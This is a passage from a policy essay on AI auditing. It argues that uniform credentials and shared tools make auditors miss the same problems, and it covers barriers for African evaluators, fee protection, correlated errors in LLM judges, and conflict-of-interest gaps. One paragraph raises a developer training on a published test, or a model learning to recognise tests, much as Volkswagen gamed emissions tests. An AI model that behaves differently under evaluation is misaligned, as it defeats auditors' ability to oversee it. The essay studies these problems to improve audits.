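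Some interviewees thought an imperfect standard was better than none, because it would get companies used to audits and could be improved later. Others feared that even a short period of symbolic audits would damage the profession's credibility. Improving a bad standard depends on discovering that it is bad, and uniform practice removes one way of doing so. For example, one test for hidden abilities might catch 90% of them and another only 50%, without anyone knowing which is better. If half of all auditors use each test, a trial on models with known hidden abilities will soon show the difference, and everyone can switch to the better one. If a committee has already made everyone use the same test, there is an even chance that it picked the worse one, and auditors will have no results from the other test to compare with their own.

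Fixed tests are also easier to game. Groves and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that made them perform better under emissions test conditions. An AI developer could train a model on a published test, and a model might learn to recognise the test without anyone intending it.

*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that no single kind of assessment is enough. Bogen's team sorted hundreds of methods by how broadly they search for problems and how independent the assessor is. A narrow test with a fixed measure is easy to repeat, while open-ended attempts to make a system misbehave can find problems nobody had listed. If a profession examined its members only on narrow tests, they would probably do less open-ended testing.

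### Who would fail to qualify?

Entry requirements could exclude people who notice things other auditors miss. In 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models.

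Adan and colleagues examined three such international exercises and twelve African evaluation projects. They asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models. African teams often supplied data, language skills and tasks while outside institutions controlled the rest. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the resources behind it achieved partial independence at most. The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed unpublished work, and twelve projects are a small sample. But the international exercises divided the work similarly among mostly rich countries, and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

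A credential could make this division permanent. AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, assumes that evaluators can already get adequate access. If a professional body admitted only evaluators who had completed evaluations under those conditions, developers would in effect choose its members, because they decide who gets access. A university group that had been refused access could not gain the experience to qualify.

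Research on AI's effects on society has a similar gap. According to Adan and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that people from poorer countries were consistently underrepresented among evaluators. The study's own interviewees were also a narrow group, since seven of the ten worked in the United States and the others in Canada, France and Britain.

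Fixed costs also favour large evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If accreditation cost $200,000, METR would spend about 0.3% of that sum on it, while a university group with $500,000 would spend 40% of its budget. Community groups, many of which have no evaluation budget, would have to rely on volunteers or a sponsor. Groves and colleagues warn that requiring a separate certificate for each national market would be impractical, and suggest that countries recognise one another's certificates. Mutual recognition would help an auditor in Nairobi only if it covered a certificate she could afford.

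Excluding these people would be unfair, and it would also make auditors more likely to miss the same problems. Three auditors who read only English will all miss a safeguard failure in Kiswahili that a less experienced Kenyan auditor might find within an hour.

### Credentials that protect fees

Established auditors gain from entry requirements even when clients don't. Suppose six developers must each hire an auditor every year, and ten firms can each handle one audit a year. Four firms will go without work, so the firms have a reason to lower their fees. If a new credential disqualifies four of them, a developer that rejects a high quote may find no other firm available, so the remaining six can all raise their fees without finding any more flaws.

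Clients should therefore be careful about taking advice on entry requirements from people who run audit firms, such as Desai, even though those people know the work best.

A professional body could check whether its credential identifies useful skills by giving members and rejected applicants the same practical test. If members find 80 of 100 planted faults and rejected applicants find 50, it does. If both groups find 80, the credential mainly protects members' fees, much as the accountants' 150-hour rule reduced entry with no measurable gain in quality. A body whose members benefit from restricted entry may not want to run this test, so a regulator or an outside funder should pay for it.

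### Shared software and AI judges

Auditors can also become alike without any training if they use the same tools. Suppose a popular testing program counts a hacking task as failed whenever the model gives the right answer in the wrong format. A model solves 18 of 50 tasks, but the program counts only ten as solved. Five audit firms that use the program will all report 20% instead of 36%, and a reader may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Shared software also has an advantage, since once one firm finds the fault, the others can correct their results.

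The risk may be greater when auditors use an AI model to judge another model's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

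Models from the same company shared more errors, but auditors can't avoid shared errors just by choosing a judge from another company. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

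A judge that shares a model's errors will mark some of them as correct. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge gives the same wrong answer to 120 of those but makes no other mistakes. The model's reported score rises from 70% to 82%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation in practice, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

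More recent evidence suggests that voting among models doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. An auditor might therefore do better to have a person check the questions on which models disagree, though with 15 models there could be a great many of them.

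These studies probably exaggerate the problem for audits. People who write multiple-choice questions deliberately include tempting wrong answers, so human test-takers would also share mistakes more often than chance predicts. An audit seldom offers a fixed list of answers. The models Kim and colleagues tested are also old, but their finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to share fewer errors. Evaluators already delegate large parts of their analysis to AI agents, as the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in did, so a study of shared errors in real audit work would be useful.

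### Four ways to keep some variety

One proposal is to standardise auditors' conduct and reports but leave their methods open. All auditors would disclose their conflicts of interest, access and limits in the same way, then test however they thought best. This fits what evaluators say they want, and auditors' errors would stay about as varied as they are now.

However, if a shared code contains a mistake, every auditor who follows it can repeat that mistake. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist in AEF-1 covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed this itself,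 although the question did not require it to. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. He gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls the firm. The forum could easily close both gaps by revising the text. A harder problem is that standard report templates influence auditors' methods. If the template has a box for cyber tests but none for accessibility, busy auditors will tend to run the cyber tests and leave out accessibility.

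Developers could also change auditors every few years, so that a new one might find what the last one missed. Rotation works only if the new auditor's errors differ from her predecessor's. She may also arrive years after the company released the flawed model, and she needs time to learn how the company works. Because there are so few frontier evaluators, a strict rotation rule might force a developer to replace a good specialist with a generalist.

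Certification with several specialist tracks would stop one profession from setting the examination for everyone. A lawyer, a security tester and a biologist would bring different knowledge to the same audit. But practice could still become uniform within each track, and if the team has only one biologist, nobody will catch the biological risk she overlooks. Groves and colleagues also note that audit firms may struggle to afford so many specialists.

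The fourth option is to let auditors use any method and score the auditors on cases with known answers. This rewards methods that work, and members of academic or community groups could take part without having a prestigious employer. But if the body publishes only each auditor's total score, auditors will copy whoever scores highest, and their errors will become more alike.

A better score would include the faults each auditor finds that the others miss. Suppose auditors A and B find the same 80 of 100 planted faults, while C finds only 60, including 15 of the 20 that A and B missed. A client who can afford only one auditor should choose A or B, but a client who can afford two should hire C and one of the others, because together they will find 95 faults, while A and B would find 80. But if the examiners overlook the same kinds of faults as A and B, they won't plant the ones that only C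 could find, and C will get no credit for being able to find them.
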